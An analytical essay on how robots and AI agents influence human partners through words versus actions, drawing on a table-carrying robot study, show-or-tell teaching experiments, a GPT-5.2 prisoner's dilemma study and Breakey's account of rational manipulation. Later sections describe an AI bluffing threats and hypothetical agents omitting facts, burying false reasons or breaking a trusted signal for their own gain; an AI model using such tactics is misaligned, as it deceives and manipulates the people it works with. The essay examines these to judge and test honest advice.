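*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) compared words and actions in a task where a person and a robot carried a table out of a room. They could turn the table so that the robot faced either toward the door or away from it. Facing the door was better because the robot's sensors could then see the exit. The participants didn't know this, and the table started at a slight angle that made the worse direction look closer. If the partners tried to turn the table in opposite directions, it didn't move.

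The robot's model of the person has two main numbers. Adaptability is the chance that the person switches to the robot's direction after the two have pushed against each other. Compliance is the chance that they switch after a spoken command. The researchers estimated both from earlier participants by dividing the number of times each person switched by the number of disagreements or commands. Most people switched immediately when the robot spoke.

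The robot earns 20 points for finishing the better way and 15 for the worse way, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. Suppose the pair finishes as soon as they agree. Giving in now is worth 15 points. Holding out for one more step is worth 18 if the person switches and 13.5 if the robot then has to give in, so it is worthwhile only if the person's chance of switching is above one third. If the robot estimates adaptability at 25% and compliance at 75%, holding out is worth about 14.6 and speaking about 16.9, so it speaks.

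The robot also updates its estimate of a person's adaptability after each refusal. Suppose it can only push, and it starts by giving equal probability to adaptabilities of 25% and 75%. After one refusal, its average estimate falls from 50% to 37.5%, and it keeps pushing. After two, the average is 30%, and it gives in. Nikolaidis and colleagues wanted it to give in to stubborn people because participants in pilot studies had lost trust in a robot that never gave in.

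In the main experiment, 151 people did the task online by watching videos and clicking buttons. One group worked with a robot that could only push. For a second group, the robot could also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task". For a third, it could give a command such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise". The researchers ran a follow-up with 52 new people, using a more confident version of the statement.

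| What the robot could do besides push | People who adapted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Say "I know the best way of doing the task" (follow-up) | 90% |
| Give a command | 100% |

The command worked significantly better than pushing alone (p < 0.001) and the first statement (p = 0.003). The differences between 60% and 79% and between 79% and 90% were not statistically significant. These percentages include people who switched after the first disagreement, before the robot said anything.

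People who worked with the commanding robot also trusted it about as much as people whose robot only pushed. The researchers could not show the same for the robot that claimed to know best.

### A command without a reason

The most successful sentence told people which way to turn the table without giving a reason, and they turned it. This result gives little support to the view that advice respects reasoning because it offers reasons.

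Several people did think of reasons for themselves. When asked afterwards, one said that the robot "wanted to see the doorway", which was correct. Another said that moving was easier for them than for the robot. They may have worked out these reasons before they obeyed, or come up with them when the researchers asked.

It could also have been sensible for participants to obey without knowing the robot's reason. Apart from a slight tilt of the table, nothing gave them a strong preference for either direction, and complying with the robot's request was the quickest way to finish. An experimenter could test whether participants respond to reasons by first explaining that the robot sees only what is in front of it, then having the robot command them to turn it away from the door. Those responding to reasons would object or at least ask why.

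The robot's statement about knowing the best way was closer to a reason, and many people rejected it. One participant wrote, "he thinks that he knows better than me". Another suspected someone had programmed the robot to oppose them. In the follow-up, one said the robot was wrong and that this had made them distrust it.

In the robot's model, the statement is a way to raise the person's adaptability, and the robot uses it on people who seem stubborn. The participants took it as a claim and considered whether it was true. By that measure, it engaged their reasoning more than the command did, even though it persuaded fewer of them. Those who doubted the robot were wrong, but they couldn't check, because the robot hadn't said why its way was better and the table wouldn't move the other way to let them compare.

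The data used to build the model also suggest that people may follow a robot's spoken advice when it is wrong. People first did the task with a robot that only pushed. In the second round, the robot aimed for the direction the pair had not settled on in the first, and began by saying that it thought it knew the best way. People who had been at least moderately adaptable in the first round became very adaptable. Many of them had presumably ended the first round facing the better way, so they were now going along with a robot that claimed the worse way was best. There was no silent second round for comparison, so we can't tell how much the robot's claim contributed.

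Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier driving study. Drivers preferred a car that explained itself by saying "There is an obstacle ahead", and they drove better with it. They could look up and see the obstacle. When the car announced that it was braking, they drove poorly. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that their own robot might have done better if it had explained more, for example by saying that its forward camera couldn't see the door, but they didn't test this.

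They also suggest that authority matters. In other research they cite, people in a simulated fire alarm followed a robot labelled as an emergency guide, including some who had just watched it navigate badly. Those people seem to have given the label more weight than what they had seen.

### Rules that are hard to show

Both ways of turning the table are easy to demonstrate, but many useful rules are not. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people play a game in which coloured shapes were worth either plus or minus one point. The teacher could see the values, while the learner saw only the shapes and had eight seconds to collect some. After each of ten rounds, half of the teachers could type messages to the learner, and the other half could replay the round while the learner watched.

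Each object was blue or pink, square or triangular, and filled or hollow. In the easiest version, one feature determined an object's value. For example, all pink objects might be good. Harder versions combined features, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes".

Demonstration works poorly here because it can leave many rules possible. Three features with two options each make eight kinds of object. Each kind can be good or bad, so there are 256 possible rules. A demonstration that reveals the value of five kinds still leaves eight rules for the learner to guess among, while a short sentence can specify the exact rule.

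In the first experiment, with 416 people, learners who received messages knew significantly more of the values at the end than learners who watched demonstrations, and the gap grew as the rules became more complex. Those who watched demonstrations tended to settle on rules that were too simple, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.045). For example, someone who saw their teacher collect mostly triangles might conclude that all triangles were good.

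In the second experiment, with 568 people, some of the teachers could not see the objects' colours and shapes, only where the good objects were. Their messages were much less useful. A teacher might write that the top two objects in the top left were bad, which didn't help in the next round because the objects had moved. Demonstrations worked about as well as before, because most teachers were collecting as many points as they could, and the learner could see what they collected.

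*Show or Tell? (2020)*, an earlier paper with nearly the same title, also found that demonstration was robust but unspecific. It also describes a drawback of precise language. Many teachers immediately said which objects were most valuable but mentioned the worthless ones much later, if at all. A listener could have taken that silence as evidence, as the children did with the squeaking toy, and drawn the wrong conclusion.

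In the 2023 experiments, people who taught by demonstration found the harder task easy, while their learners found it difficult. Teachers and learners who used messages tended to agree about how hard the task was. Learners who watched a demonstration therefore had to do more of the reasoning, often with worse results.

The following example counts against judging an influence by how much thinking it causes. Someone who hears "filled pink and hollow blue" may apply the rule without effort, and will correctly leave a hollow pink square alone. A learner who has thought hard but decided that everything pink is good will take the square and lose a point. Under the reasons test, the person who heard the rule does better, because their choices change with the facts that matter.

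The experiments covered only one kind of knowledge, and the learners couldn't ask questions. Sumers and colleagues note that people often teach music, dance, cooking and martial arts by demonstration, even though they have plenty of words for them. Chopping an onion, for example, is hard to learn well from written instructions alone. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), simulated agents did better with demonstrations on easy tasks, but language became more effective as the tasks got harder.

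### A chat before the game

An agent can tell its partner at any time what it would do in a situation that hasn't happened, but this is difficult to show through actions. For example, an agent that always cooperates shows that it is willing to cooperate, but not what it would do if its partner cheated.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied 234 people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player chose to cooperate or defect. They got 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other got nothing. After every round, there was an 80% chance of another. Each person played seven games.

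Three groups knowingly played against an AI chatbot, GPT-5.2, which had no memory of earlier games. One group couldn't chat with it. The second could chat with it before the first round of each game, and the third before every round. A fourth group chatted with another person before every round.

People cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with a single chat before each game, and 85% with a chat before every round. Those who played and chatted with another person cooperated in 76%.

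The AI's opening moves hardly differed between the groups, and it cooperated in the first round of nearly every game even without chat. People cooperated in about 90% of first rounds in the groups that chatted with the AI, but in only 58% in the group without chat. This group learned something from the AI's actions, because the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. With a single chat before play, that share was 79% in the first three games.

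Words may have helped partly because a friendly opening move doesn't show whether the AI will cooperate whatever happens or copy its partner's last move. The difference affects whether defecting pays off. Games last five rounds on average, so against an AI that always cooperates, someone who always defects can expect 5 × 37 = 185 points, compared with 150 for always cooperating. Against an AI that copies, always defecting brings 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, or 105 in total. Someone can find out which kind of AI they are facing by defecting, but doing so breaks the cooperation.

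Of the messages the chatting AI sent before the first round, 98% contained a recognisable rule for the whole game, such as copying the other player's previous choice. A person who believed the AI would follow its rule had a good reason to cooperate, which would disappear if the rule changed. This is a good example of words influencing someone through their reasoning.

It probably isn't the whole explanation. The silent AI almost always retaliated when people defected, so its partners could have learned its rule after a game or two, yet they cooperated in only 55% of rounds in the last three games. The people who could chat also made commitments of their own, in 39% of their messages before play. Anwar and Georgalos mention earlier research suggesting that discussion increases cooperation because people feel bound by their promises. If so, the participants who could chat cooperated partly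 because they had given their word, whatever they thought of the AI's.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the group without chat played at a laboratory in Birmingham, while the groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster. But the researchers used the same software and recruited similar students, and the change of city seems unlikely to account for a difference of 35 percentage points.

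The AI's threats were also less reliable than its promises. When chat was available before every round, players who said they would cooperate if their partner cooperated kept their word 98% of the time, but players who threatened to punish a defection did so only half the time. Anwar and Georgalos present this as a finding about the participants, but the count includes both the participants and the AI, and about 97% of the threats came from the AI. The AI may have been bluffing, or it and its partner may have made peace in the next chat. Either way, someone who took the threats literally would have expected more punishment than they got.

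There is also some evidence that people became less wary. Among those who chatted before every round, an estimated 40% of those facing the AI cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% of those facing another person. Someone who would cooperate whatever the AI did fails the reasons test, since a partner who starts cheating gives them a reason to stop. But the AI rarely cheated first, and fewer than one in six rounds against it could help distinguish unconditional cooperators from people who would have retaliated.

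### True words that mislead

Advice is at its best when it gives the partner an honest rule they can test. But advice can also leave out facts the partner would have wanted to consider. Suppose the agent wants its partner to plate the soup and sincerely believes that this is best. It truthfully tells them that they are nearer the counter, that the soup is done and that orders are piling up. It also knows that the plates are hot, but thinks this doesn't matter because there is a cloth on the counter. It doesn't mention the heat because it suspects the partner would refuse if they knew.

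*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes rational manipulation as a persuader using truths to argue for a conclusion they believe, while deliberately leaving out another truth that the listener might count against it. The persuader leaves it out because they think it would mislead, and the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

In Breakey's example, Anna and Bob are discussing abortion, and Anna leaves out some facts about fetal development because she thinks Bob would draw the wrong conclusion from them. Anna might say that she gave Bob sound reasons for something true and that he had agreed to the discussion. Breakey replies that Bob agreed to an exchange in which he could judge whatever he found relevant, and that Anna did part of the judging for him without telling him.

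This fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", which is close to our disclosure test. If the partner learned that the agent had kept quiet about the hot plates to get its way, they would no longer find its three good arguments sufficient and would want to know what else it had left out. The advice also partly fails the reasons test. The partner would change their mind if the soup weren't done, but not if the plates became dangerously hot, because they know nothing about the plates. The agent has therefore steered its partner with words in the same way the other agent did with its trips through the passage.

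Breakey doesn't count all selective argument as rational manipulation. He makes an exception for people who lack the time to say everything and choose what they consider the strongest points. In a timed kitchen, the agent could use that excuse in the first round, but hardly in the twentieth. He also excludes cases where the listener should expect a one-sided argument, as with a salesperson or a lawyer in court. Putting the best arguments first isn't rational manipulation either, though he allows, citing the philosopher George Tsai, that it may be wrongly paternalistic.

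The lazy agent, by contrast, wants its partner to plate so that it can avoid walking. It doesn't believe plating is best for the team, so it isn't a rational manipulator in Breakey's sense. Breakey doesn't think an argument is acceptable just because it falls outside his definition, and this agent's silence about its motive is surely worse than the first agent's silence about the plates.

Advice can also escape scrutiny when there is too much of it to check. Suppose an agent gives three reasons for plating, one of them false, and its partner has time to check two. The partner has a 67% chance of catching the false one. If the agent gives ten reasons, two of them false, and the partner still checks two, the chance of catching a false one falls to 38%. The partner could question any of the reasons but doesn't have time to question them all. Trusting the agent more because it gave ten reasons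 makes the partner even easier to mislead.

This matters for AI partners because they write a lot. In the prisoner's dilemma study, the AI's messages were long, while half of the messages between people were only one or two words. Participants who chatted before every round had two minutes to deal with what the AI wrote.

At the other extreme, a reason can be empty. "You plate, because the soup needs plating" gives the partner no more information than "you plate". Someone who refuses the short version but accepts the longer one has responded to the word "because". An experimenter could test advice by replacing a real reason with an empty one of about the same length. If just as many people comply, the content of the real reason probably didn't persuade them.

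### Saying it and showing it

Agents rarely have to choose between words and actions. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Sharing visual teaching categories through language* (2023), people taught each other categories using examples, explanations or both. Examples and explanations worked equally well when teachers could provide as much of either as they wanted, and using both worked best. When teachers could provide only a little, explanations were more reliable than examples.

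Explicit advice and action also make up for each other's weaknesses. Nikolaidis and colleagues recommend that a robot show people why its way is better when the reason isn't obvious, and suggest that in a repeated task it might be best to let the person see the robot miss the exit. A robot could do this once with the table turned the wrong way and then say "I can't see the door from here". The person could then check the robot's claim and would know how to interpret its failure.

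Words can also repair a misleading demonstration. Successful trips through the passage don't show that the agent waited for the waiter to leave, no matter how many there are. The agent can explain this by saying, "I can see the waiter and you can't, and he's in the way about half the time." The person can still learn from the trips how wide the passage is and how to carry soup through it, and they can check what the agent said by making a few trips themselves. Similarly, a teacher who makes a toy squeak can add that it does other things too, so that children keep looking.

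The agent also doesn't have to talk all the time. In the prisoner's dilemma study, one chat before each game had almost as much effect as a chat before every round. If the same is true in kitchens, the agent and its partner could agree before the first order that a plate on the left of the counter means "the soup is ready, please take it". The agent could then put a plate there without interrupting its partner, who would know what it means and could still check the pot and object if the soup isn't cooked.

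This works only if the agent keeps to the agreement. Suppose it has explained the signal honestly and its partner has stopped checking the pot. If the agent now puts out a plate early because it wants the onions to itself, the partner is more likely to take the plate than if the two had never spoken.
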